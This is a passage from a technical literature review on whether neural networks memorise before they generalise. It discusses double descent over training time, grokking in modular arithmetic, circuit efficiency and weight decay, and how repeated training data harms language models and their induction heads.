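Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, a paper from seven months before *Deep Double Descent*, looked more closely at what a network learns first. In one experiment the network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. They compared it throughout training with a linear classifier, which only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If *F* is the network's prediction, *L* the linear classifier's prediction and *Y* the correct label, their measure is

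*μ* = *I*(*F*; *Y*) − *I*(*F*; *Y* | *L*)

The first term is the number of bits that the network's prediction provides about the label. The second is the number of bits it adds once the linear classifier's prediction is known. If *μ* equals the first term, the linear classifier accounts for all the information the network provides about the label.

When the network first did as well as the linear classifier, *μ* was 80 per cent of the first term. For a random classifier equally informative about the labels, it would have been 31 per cent. The network was therefore learning something close to a linear function, not just any function of that accuracy. It then improved by learning patterns that no linear classifier can express. *μ* stayed roughly level, even when training continued until the network had fitted every training image, so the network kept the simple pattern while it memorised.

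This evidence supports the first premise, since functions learned early are simple, but they are simple in a different sense from Vaintrob's. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, one for each colour value in an image, and takes far more bits to write down than a single stored label. Networks still learn it first because each training step averages the gradient over a batch of images. Thousands of images contribute to a change that helps them all, whereas only one contributes to a change that stores its label. Going by these experiments, a network whose training stops early has memorised less.

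Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate how very wide two-layer networks change during training. The networks' complexity grew slowly, and they learned useful features well before they overfitted, meaning that they fitted noise at the expense of accuracy on new examples. However, training favoured low complexity only if the initial weights already had low complexity, so a short run does not guarantee a simple network.

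### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

If networks learn general patterns first and store noise afterwards, the test error should fall and then rise during training. It does, but in large networks it can later fall again. Researchers had already seen this pattern, called double descent, when they increased the size of a network. *Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran and colleagues, showed that it also occurs during a single training run.

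Their main example is ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with about 10,000 of the 50,000 labels (20 per cent) changed to wrong ones. In the smallest versions of the network, the test error fell throughout training. In medium-sized versions, which could only just fit the training data, it fell and then rose, so stopping early gave the lowest error. In large versions, it fell, rose until the network had nearly fitted the training data, and fell again. The same thing happened with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with a five-layer network on CIFAR-10. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, the error at the end of training was sometimes lower than at the first minimum.

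They explain the peak by comparing effective model complexity with the number of training examples, *n*. When complexity is well below or well above *n*, raising it should reduce the test error. When the two are about equal, raising it may help or hurt. At that point the network can fit the data in essentially only one way, and fitting the wrong labels distorts the rest of what it learns. When complexity is well above *n*, many solutions fit, and training can find one that stores the wrong labels with little effect on the rest. Theory confirms this explanation only for linear models. Arpit and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of the effect on MNIST, where noisy data required a larger network for the best results on new images.

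In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. They tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. For about 100 epochs the network fitted only the correct labels. From then until about epoch 7,000 it also fitted the wrong ones, and the test loss rose. Between epochs 7,000 and 100,000 the test loss fell again, although the network still fitted the wrong labels. During training, the network's internal responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class became less alike, particularly in the later layers. Kubo and colleagues think this separation allowed the network to treat the wrong labels as exceptions.

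At epoch 100 the network had therefore stored hardly any of the roughly 15,000 wrong labels, and by the end it had stored nearly all of them. Memorising increased with training time even while the test loss was improving. After epoch 7,000 the network was still memorising, but in a way that did less harm, so a researcher who looked only at the test loss would wrongly conclude that it had stopped.

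It is unclear how often double descent matters in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues note that many of their effects disappear if each training run is stopped at its best point. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that double descent generally does not show up in studies of how language models improve with scale.

### Fast patterns and slow patterns

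Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, disputed the explanation in terms of complexity. They argued that double descent over training time occurs because different parts of a model learn at different speeds. Their simplest case is again linear regression. After *t* steps of size *η*, a feature of strength *s* and true weight *θ* contributes approximately

*sθ*²(1 − *ηs*)^(2*t*) + (*v*/*n*)(1 − (1 − *ηs*)^*t*)²

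to the test error, where *v* is the amount of noise in the labels. The first part is what the model has yet to learn about the feature, and it falls with time. The second is the noise that the model has absorbed along with the feature, and it rises. Their sum is a U-shaped curve.

In one example, a model learns two features. The strong feature has *s* = 1 and *θ* = 1.5, and the weak one has *s* = 0.0225 and *θ* = 10. They are equally important, since *sθ*² is 2.25 for each, but with equal step sizes the model learns the strong feature about 44 times faster. The total error falls as the model learns the strong feature, rises as it fits noise, and falls again as it learns the weak feature. If the weak feature is given larger steps so that the model learns both at once, the error falls and rises only once, and its minimum is lower. The model has far fewer parameters than training examples, so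 the second fall does not require a network large enough to memorise its data.

The same remedy worked on real networks. In the five-layer network from *Deep Double Descent*, with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the final layer was learning faster than the others. When Heckel and Yilmaz reduced that layer's step size, the double descent disappeared and the best test error improved. Slowing learning in the later half of ResNet-18 also removed double descent.

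The effective model complexity hypothesis is compatible with the effect of step sizes, since they are part of the training procedure. But it allows the error to go either way when complexity is close to *n*, so it predicts very little about the region where the peak occurs. The explanation based on speed is more specific and has further support. A later paper reports that Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, avoided epochwise double descent by removing the slow features or speeding up their learning.

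*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data (2025)* may be another example. It reports that large networks sorting collision events into four types showed double descent over training on 7 million events split unequally among the types, but not on 800,000 events split equally. The paper suggests this is because unequal classes change how fast the network learns each feature. The two data sets also differed in size, so the comparison is weak evidence.

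#### One account of grokking and double descent

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, extended the idea to grokking. They describe a network as a set of patterns. The probability that a pattern classifies a training example correctly after time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = *γ* / (1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *b*)))

where *α* is how fast the network learns the pattern, *b* is the time at which it is halfway there, and *γ* is the highest probability it reaches. A separate number, *g*, gives the pattern's success on new examples.

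Three patterns are enough to produce both double descent and grokking. The network quickly learns a rough heuristic that generalises well, then a memorising pattern that generalises badly, and finally a slow pattern that generalises well. If the heuristic is useful and the slow pattern covers only part of the data, the test error shows double descent. If the heuristic is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, the network groks.

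This only works if the network ends up preferring the slow pattern. Suppose the memorising pattern has *g* = 0, the slow pattern has *g* = 1, and both fit every training example. If the network used them equally on new examples, its test accuracy would stop at 50 per cent. To reach 100 per cent, it has to rely on the slow pattern wherever both apply. Davies and colleagues build this preference into their model as an assumption, so the model describes the switch to the general rule without explaining it. The efficiency argument in the previous section is one possible explanation.

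Even so, the account helps to reconcile the evidence on noisy photographs with Vaintrob's claim. A network quickly learns useful heuristics for photographs, so it generalises after a short run, but modular arithmetic has almost no such heuristics. Davies and colleagues found one in division modulo 97, where zero divided by anything is zero, but it applies to only one problem in 97. Networks learn it early, and their test accuracy briefly rises above chance. As they start to memorise, accuracy on the remaining problems drops below chance. If training stops there, the network has memorised its examples and learned almost nothing else.

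They also claim that patterns appear in a similar order as a network gets larger. To test this, they trained small transformers on division modulo 97, varying the network's width and the number of training steps, up to 400,000. For a range of widths, the test loss fell, rose sharply and fell again during training. When the number of steps was fixed and large enough, the loss followed the same pattern as width increased. This was the first demonstration of grokking as a function of network size.

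The resemblance may be weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Arpit and colleagues found that wider networks usually need fewer steps to fit the same data, so at any given step a wide network has fitted more of the data than a narrow one. Increasing size could therefore produce the same sequence as increasing training time merely by speeding up training. The result is also hard to reconcile with Song and Ye's experiment on modular division, in which the smaller of the networks that could learn the task found the rule without memorising first. Both studies used small transformers, so the difference presumably comes from the details of training.

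### Complexity on training inputs and on new inputs

The experiments with wrong labels show that a network can memorise heavily and still behave simply on new images. One number cannot describe such a network's complexity, so *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) measured it separately on training and test inputs.

Their measure applies to any model whose prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels. If *wᵢ*(*x*) is the weight that the model gives to training label *i* when it makes a prediction for the input *x*, the number of effective parameters is

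*p* = *n* × the average over inputs *x* of Σ *wᵢ*(*x*)²

With *n* = 1,000, a model that always predicts the average of all the labels gives each a weight of 1/1,000, so the squared weights add up to 1/1,000 and *p* is 1. If it averages the labels of the ten most similar examples, *p* is 100. If it copies the label of the most similar example, *p* is 1,000. A model that copies the stored label for each training input and averages all the labels for any other input would have 1,000 effective parameters on training inputs and only one on new inputs.

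Neural networks do not compute their predictions as weighted sums of the training labels, but a single small training step changes those predictions by an amount approximately linear in the labels. Jeffares and colleagues added up these changes over a whole training run to recover the weight on each label. The method takes a lot of computation, and they used it on small problems with a single output.

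They first trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. The number of effective parameters, their measure of complexity, kept rising with width on training images. On test images, it rose until the networks were large enough to fit all the training data, then fell. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different (2025)* describes a similar reversal with a different measure. As a model's parameter count grows beyond the number of training examples, the data determine each parameter less strongly, and the solution can become more compressible.

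The same separation appeared over time in two examples of grokking. The figures for training and test inputs moved apart as the test error kept falling after the network had fitted its training data, and this happened later when generalisation came later.

One of these two examples, which uses MNIST, is doubtful because it depends on unusually large initial weights. With ordinary initial weights, Jeffares and colleagues found that the network generalised in about 100 steps instead of 100,000. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, have since argued that the MNIST example is not real grokking. They examine a network's final layer separately from the earlier layers, and conclude that the unusual set-up damages the earlier layers' features at the start of training, which makes generalisation look delayed. They diagnose an example of double descent over training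 time in a similar way.

In modular addition and two other standard grokking tasks, Chou and colleagues found that the earlier layers improve gradually from the start of training, while the final layer adapts to the training examples much faster. This suggests that a network starts learning the rule even in a short run, but the run ends before the network has learned it well enough to use.

### Where the likeness between time and size ends

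Longer training and larger networks both let a network fit more examples, and both can take it past the point where fitting more examples harms its performance on new ones. But longer training does not make up for a network being too small. Kubo and colleagues also trained two smaller networks for a million epochs, ten times as long as the large one. These ended up fitting the correct and wrong labels about as well as the large network did, but their test loss never came down a second time. They had fewer layers as well as fewer parameters, so depth may be part of the reason. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation (2022)* varied only the width of its networks, and those below a certain width did not recover within 4,000 epochs either.

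Label noise matters more for the peak in test error over training time than for the peak over network size. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and on translation between languages, without any wrong labels. They found a peak in test error as they enlarged the networks, but not as they trained them for longer.

The second fall in test error also seems to have a different cause in the two cases. Part of a network's error is variance, which is how much its predictions would change if it had trained on a different sample of the same data. As networks grow, variance rises and then falls, which can produce double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz measured variance in the five-layer network during training and found that it kept rising, so something else must have reduced the error. They attribute the reduction to the slower layers catching up.

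Early stopping and a penalty on large weights can largely replace each other in linear regression, but they have opposite effects in modular arithmetic. The penalty makes networks generalise sooner, which Davies and colleagues suggest is because it hinders memorising, and the networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained without any regularisation never generalised. The penalty continues to act after a network has fitted its data, pushing it towards a solution with smaller weights. Stopping early leaves the network with the examples it has memorised and no time to reach that solution.

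Short training therefore limits complexity mainly by leaving out whatever a network learns slowly. A network trained on photographs with wrong labels is slow to learn the labels it has to memorise, while one trained on modular division is slow to learn the rule.

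## Which solution is learned first in grokking

Modular arithmetic is the best case for the idea that short training favours memorising, because networks can learn the rule extremely late. In *Grokking*, the first report of the effect, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to learn the relationships between symbols from the equations alone.

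The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly after fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to do as well on the test equations. Stopping the run between step 1,000 and step 100,000 would have left a network that had done little more than memorise the training equations.

Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalisation can start. They left out weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In another experiment, on composing permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Training and test accuracy also rose more closely together when the training set was larger. Long delays were typical only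 of training sets barely large enough for the network to generalise.

On the permutation task, when the training set held between 25 and 30 per cent of the equations, removing one percentage point made the median time to generalise 40 to 50 per cent longer. Going from 30 to 25 per cent would therefore make it about five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Vaintrob's comparison of short training with low diversity works well in this range, because a network with too few steps and a network with slightly too few examples are both still memorising, and a longer run can make up for the missing examples.

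Networks never learned some rules. After 100,000 steps of training on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they had only memorised their examples, even when those examples made up 95 per cent of the table.

### Inside the network during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what changes inside a network before its test accuracy rises. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. Every step used all the training sums, so each epoch was one step. The network soon fitted the training sums, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs.

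From the final weights, they worked out how the network adds. It gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly the sum of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

over five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50 and the correct answer 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For the wrong answer 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2. One cosine would not be enough. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The five cosines all equal 1 only at the right answer.

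Once they knew which five frequencies the rule used, Nanda and colleagues could measure the rule and the stored answers separately throughout training. They deleted every other frequency to see how well the rule did by itself, and deleted these five to see how well the network did without it. They divided the run into three phases. During memorisation, the network fits the training sums without the rule. During circuit formation, it gradually builds the rule, but test accuracy stays low because the memorising part of the network still gives confident wrong answers to sums outside the training set, and these outweigh the rule's answers. During cleanup, weight decay removes the stored answers and test accuracy jumps.

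*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases in networks that learn other group operations, such as composing permutations, but describes the phases as partly overlapping. Song and Ye saw an even larger overlap in a network learning division modulo 113. By epoch 40, the features its final rule would use already had twice the share of total strength they would have if all features were equally strong. The network reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training data at about epoch 55 and on the test data at about epoch 95.

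If training stops during the delay before generalisation, the network answers from memory but already contains part of the general rule. Short training therefore favours memorising in the network's outputs, but less clearly in its internals. This matters for Vaintrob's plan to use short runs to isolate one kind of circuit.

### Why the rule takes over

The three phases describe the change without explaining why a network that already gets every training sum right should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a reason based on weight decay. A network computes a score for each answer, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Even when every training answer is correct, larger logits make the network more confident and lower its loss. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay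 penalises. The total that training minimises is

prediction loss + *α* · ½‖*θ*‖²

where ‖*θ*‖, the parameter norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Efficiency in this account is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. (Vaintrob counts the cost of a circuit in bits instead.) If the rule is more efficient than the stored answers, the network can lower the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the memory.

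Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and a memorising one that was correct on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. When the memorising table needed twice as much norm and the correct table was learned slowly, the correct table began to grow significantly only around step 2,500 and then replaced the other. When the correct table needed more norm, it never grew. When both tables were learned equally quickly, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

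In grokking, the network memorises answers before it learns the rule because memorising is faster. Varma and colleagues leave open why the rule takes longer to develop. A short run therefore produces the solution that the network learns fastest, even if a long run would end with a more efficient one.

### Training sets too small for the rule

The same theory predicts that training for longer will not always help. Memorising needs a larger norm as the number of training examples grows, but the norm needed for the rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical data set size at which memorising and the rule are equally efficient.

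To check this, they trained some one-layer transformers on random labels, and others on so many sums modulo 113 that more than 95 per cent of the output came from the rule. Only the memorising networks needed more norm as the data set grew. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the networks that used the rule.

Varma and colleagues then continued training networks that had trained on all 12,769 sums and answered every one correctly, this time using only small subsets of between 390 and 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples, so they were not simply overwriting old knowledge with new facts. The subset size at which accuracy collapsed hardly depended on the strength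 of weight decay. The theory predicts this because changing the strength of weight decay does not change which circuit is more efficient.

Ungrokking fits poorly with the claim that short training and low diversity have similar effects. If training had stopped soon after the switch to the small subset, the network would have kept the rule, but further training made it memorise. Extra steps lead away from memorising when there is enough data for the rule to be the more efficient solution, as in the permutation task, and towards it when there is less.

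According to the theory, a network near the critical size can settle on a mixture of the two solutions. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training 200 networks from random weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, which the researchers call semi-grokking. One of their examples reached 83 per cent. Other networks stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before it changed. One of these, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 per cent.

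These experiments also gave Varma and colleagues reason to doubt that there is a single critical size. Starting from random weights, one network reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with around 2,000 training sums. Networks that had already learned the rule kept the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The researchers call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. Even without an exact threshold, both sets of experiments show that fewer distinct sums lead to more memorising.

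#### How much depends on weight decay

Grokking without weight decay is a larger problem for the theory. The most famous example, the run on division modulo 97, used none, although Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation in their experiments. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent alone has an effect similar to weight decay but weaker, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible.

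The amount of weight decay also affects whether there is a memorising stage. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler task, which was to determine whether the first three digits of a string of thirty zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. With very little weight decay, the networks memorised their training strings and never generalised. With more, they memorised first and generalised later. With more still, training and test loss fell together. With too much, they learned nothing. Pearce and colleagues call grokking "a contingent phenomenon" for this reason.

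They also found that one small network, trained on modular addition without weight decay, began to generalise and then switched to memorising. With other settings, networks generalised, memorised and then generalised again. Whether a short run on modular addition produces generalisation or memorisation can therefore depend on ordinary settings such as the amount of weight decay.

### The most complex point of the run

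Even where memorising comes first, it is not the simpler solution when complexity means description length. The networks that DeMoss and colleagues compressed became simpler as they generalised, so stopping such a run during the delay before generalisation would give a more complex network than letting it finish.

This finding depends on how the networks were compressed. Most of the information in a trained network's weights is noise from its random initialisation and from training, and an ordinary file compressor preserves that noise. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training. They therefore simplified each network first, by approximating its weight matrices with simpler ones and rounding the numbers to a coarse grid. They searched many combinations of these two steps for the smallest file that kept the change in loss within a set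 limit. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with ordinary compression alone.

Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as the full method did. This cruder compression hid the rise and fall in the networks that learned addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay. The full method showed the pattern for several limits on the change in loss, so the choice of limit does not seem to have produced it.

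DeMoss and colleagues also argue that parameter norm is a poor measure of complexity. A weight between 0 and *λ*, stored to a precision of *δ*, can hold log₂(*λ*/*δ*) bits. With *λ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.001, that is about 10 bits. Halving *λ* saves only one bit, because the weight can still hold information in its fine detail. Weight decay limits the size of the weights but not their precision, so it does not guarantee a simple network. Even if Varma and colleagues are right about which circuit needs less norm, their result does not by itself show which one has the shorter description.

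A short training run can still leave a network simple if it ends before the network has memorised much. But that network would not have fitted its training data, either by memorising or by generalising.

### How long each solution takes

If learning speed determines which solution a short run produces, the useful measurements are how long a network takes to memorise and how long it takes to generalise. Davies and colleagues explained grokking by assuming that networks learn some patterns faster than others. Song and Ye later measured memorisation and generalisation times separately for modular division.

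They first measured capacity on random labels. If *V* is the number of possible symbols and *pᵢ* is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label of example *i*, the number of stored bits is

*M* = Σ (log₂ *V* + log₂ *pᵢ*)

With 115 symbols, a label counts as 0 bits if the network can only guess it, 5.8 bits if the network gives it a probability of ½, and 6.8 bits if the network is certain of it. Song and Ye trained networks of six widths on 1,000 to 9,300 random examples and recorded the most that each network stored. This maximum rose almost exactly linearly with the number of parameters, with a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter. The largest network had only about 21,000 parameters, so applying this slope to most of the networks in the main experiment is an extrapolation.

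Dividing the number of bits in the training labels by the network's capacity gives the fraction *f* of the capacity that the labels would fill. Song and Ye defined memorisation time as the number of epochs a network needs to get 99 per cent of an equally large set of random labels right. Generalisation time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99 per cent on the test equations. They fitted these formulas to ten primes between 97 and 139:

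memorisation time = 2.94 · e^(15.5*f*)

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ · *p*^(−0.452) · *P*^(−1.11)

where *p* is the prime and *P* is the number of parameters. Larger networks are faster at both, but size usually makes more difference to memorising. For division modulo 113, the formulas give:

| Fraction of capacity filled, *f* | Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
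| 0.1 | 552,000 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 110,000 | 6,800 | 240 |

The larger network would memorise the answers first, so a run of 20 epochs would leave it with stored answers and no working rule. The smaller one would find the rule after about 240 epochs, long before it could memorise the answers, so stopping it early would leave it with an unfinished rule.

The exact numbers are unreliable. Song and Ye fitted the memorisation formula only to cases where *f* was at least 0.22, so its value at 0.1 is an extrapolation. The earlier figures of 37 and 3,100 epochs come from a second curve, fitted to a wider range of random-label timings. Both curves probably underestimate the time when *f* is large, because Song and Ye stopped each run at 5,000 epochs and left out those that had not finished. When they let two networks with *f* = 0.49 continue, memorising took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs. The network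 that reached 99 per cent on its training data at epoch 55 and on its test data at epoch 95 had about 554,000 parameters, so the formulas underestimate its times as well, though they get the order right.

#### Predicting which networks memorise first

Song and Ye counted a network size as grokking consistently if test accuracy reached 98 per cent after training accuracy reached 99 per cent in all ten runs. Only their larger networks did so. If the relative speed of memorising and generalising explains this, consistent grokking should begin at the size where memorising becomes faster.

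The ten primes fall in almost the same order whether ranked by this crossing point or by the size at which consistent grokking began (rank correlation 0.988). The crossing point predicted the onset better than the network's capacity did, but grokking typically began at sizes about 32 per cent below it. This gap varied with the training settings, and there were too few usable results to tell whether the prediction works for deeper networks. The test is also not fully independent, because generalisation time and the delay both come from the same record of test accuracy.

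Many of the delays between memorising and generalising were also very short. For division modulo 113, the shortest delay in ten runs was two or three epochs in networks of around 150,000 parameters. A delay this short counts as memorising first by the paper's definition, but it is very different from needing a thousand times as many steps to generalise as to memorise.

The way they measured training accuracy may exaggerate the advantage of small networks. They recorded it with dropout on, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training, but measured test accuracy with dropout off. When they turned dropout off to score memorisation on random labels, the memorisation times were between 2 and 14 times shorter, with the biggest change in narrow networks. Some networks that seemed to generalise without a delay may therefore have fitted their training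 data slightly earlier than recorded. Even so, these results don't suggest that having fewer parameters makes a network that can learn the task more likely to memorise it.

#### Where consistent grokking ends

The two formulas also predict that consistent grokking should disappear for large primes. The training set grows roughly with the square of the prime, so a network has to be much larger to memorise it quickly, but a larger network also learns the rule sooner. The formulas predict that above *p* ≈ 168, memorising is never faster than learning the rule at any network size. The 95 per cent interval for this threshold is wide, from about 149 to 193.

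Consistent grokking became rarer but continued past 168. Song and Ye still found it at three network sizes for *p* = 173 and at one size each for 181 and 191. At the larger primes where it was absent, some individual runs still showed a delay. At one size for *p* = 197, eight of the ten networks memorised first, but by only one or two epochs.

A further experiment at *p* = 197 reduced the number of training examples. With half of all pairs, about 19,300 equations, no network size grokked in every run. Consistent grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40 per cent of pairs, about 210,000 with 30 per cent, and about 110,000 with 25 per cent. These follow-up experiments used five runs for each size instead of ten, which makes it easier for a size to count as consistent, but the trend is large. The prime and the number of possible answers stayed the same, so this is better evidence about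 diversity than the comparison between primes.

Fewer distinct examples fill less of a network's capacity, so the network can memorise them faster. A smaller network memorises more slowly, because the same examples fill more of its capacity. In these experiments, a short run is more likely to end in memorising when the data has low diversity, and less likely when the network has few parameters.

### Grokking outside small arithmetic tasks

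In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar object that grokking is mostly limited to contrived settings. Nearly all examples use small algorithmic data sets, and the effect weakens as the data set grows. They report that attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed. In large-scale training, test performance usually follows training performance closely.

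Researchers have produced grokking in other settings, but they have had to set up the conditions for it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that the examples on non-algorithmic data depend on greatly enlarged initial weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) induced it on algorithmic data by adding irrelevant dimensions to the input. They also found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks, and concluded that it may be possible wherever both complexity and error guide the search for a solution. Their result suggests that grokking can occur in a wider range of models, but doesn't show that it is common.

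Sources disagree somewhat about grokking in large models. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) cites Li and colleagues as having confirmed grokking in the pre-training and fine-tuning of large transformers. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the largest models may be grokking many things at different speeds, which could be hard to see in their overall accuracy.

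The objection does not undermine the explanations of grokking in small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the accounts by Nanda and Varma as the explanation of what happens in modular addition, and Jeffares and van der Schaar think grokking is useful for testing broader theories of learning. Their objection matters more for Vaintrob's claim, which is about training in general. If grokking is rare, it is weak evidence that short runs usually lead to memorising.

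Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect a different pattern in language models. In modular addition, one group of circuits memorises and is learned quickly, and another generalises and is learned slowly, with none in between. Language models must learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in speed and efficiency. A model would then learn some general rules early and memorise some facts late, so a short run would not end in a single memorising stage.

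## Fewer distinct examples, repeated more often

Vaintrob's second premise is that low data diversity acts like short training. Researchers can test part of this on language models by fixing the length of a run and varying only how many different texts it contains. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with up to about a billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main runs, 90 per cent of the tokens came from text used once, and the other 10 per cent came from a small subset repeated many times.

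The repeated text always totalled 10 billion tokens in these runs, so a smaller subset meant more repeats. The subset could be 1 billion tokens shown 10 times, 100 million shown 100 times or 10 million shown 1,000 times. To measure the harm, Hernandez and colleagues worked out how large a model trained only on unique text would need to be to match the test loss of the model trained with repeated text. They call this the effective model size.

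When 100 million tokens were repeated 100 times each during training, a model with 800 million parameters had about the same test loss as a 400-million-parameter model trained without the repetition. Leaving out the repeated tokens, which made up a tenth of the training data, would have raised the loss much less. By this measure, low data diversity had a similar effect to using a smaller network.

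### Why the harm peaks at middling repetition

The harm was greatest at an intermediate level of repetition, at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero. Showing a large subset a few times did little damage, as did showing a tiny subset very many times.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated tenth costs the larger model half its effective size, its average loss during training is

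0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore favours memorising even though the model gets worse at everything else. If the subset is very large, the model can't memorise it. If it is tiny, memorising it takes up little of the model's capacity.

Vaintrob's efficiency argument leads to a similar conclusion. In a run that shows *T* items in total, storing an item that appears *R* times improves the fit by *R*/*T*. Storing an item shown 100 times therefore improves the fit 100 times as much as storing an item shown once. Repetition did not affect the threshold in the prefix-sorting task because every example appeared equally often.

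The effect of model size fits less well with Vaintrob's claim. With 122 repeats, models below about 100 million parameters performed almost normally, and only larger ones did worse. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about half their size, but a model with a billion parameters performed like one 80% of its size. A small network can avoid this loss of performance because it lacks the capacity to memorise the repeated text. Low diversity makes a model perform like a smaller one by making it memorise more, whereas a model that really is smaller may memorise less.

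Short training can also limit the harm from low diversity. When Hernandez and colleagues raised the share of repeated data to 90 per cent, several models showed double descent within a single run: their test loss fell, rose and then fell again. Stopping before the rise would have avoided the worst of the damage.

### Damage to copying and induction heads

Memorising harmed some abilities more than others. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row. A model that can copy should find the later repetitions easy to predict, whatever the paragraph is about. When repeated data made up only 3 per cent of the training data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as models three times smaller, though their general test loss was no worse than that of models 1.15 times smaller.

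Transformers are thought to copy with the help of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. An induction head works with another attention head to continue a pattern. Suppose a text contains the name "Potters", which the model splits into the tokens "Pot" and "ters". When "Pot" appears again, the induction head retrieves the token that followed it last time and makes "ters" a more likely prediction. This rule is general because it works equally well on random tokens.

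Hernandez and colleagues measured how strongly attention heads attended to the correct earlier token in repeated random sequences, to see whether repetition in the training data had damaged these heads. With 3 per cent repeated data, the models scored on average like models about 1.5 times smaller, though elsewhere the paper gives the factor as 2. The heads' scores fell disproportionately to the general loss only when repeated data made up a small share of training, whereas copying suffered disproportionately at every share tested.

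The effect is easiest to see in very small models. A model with a single layer can't form an induction head but can learn a simpler kind of copying. After training on unique text, such a model gave "ters" a probability of over 97 per cent at each of the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph. When 10 per cent of the training data was repeated, the probability was less than 4 per cent each time. In a two-layer model, a head that does this simpler copying seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. Hernandez and colleagues tried to confirm this by tracing how much each head contributed to the predictions, but found no clear evidence of how the damage happened.

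These results are good evidence that memorising can displace a general rule. They also show that a model trained on repeated data does not behave exactly like a smaller model. If repetition had only made the model 1.15 times smaller, its copying would have suffered by the same factor, but it suffered by a factor of three.

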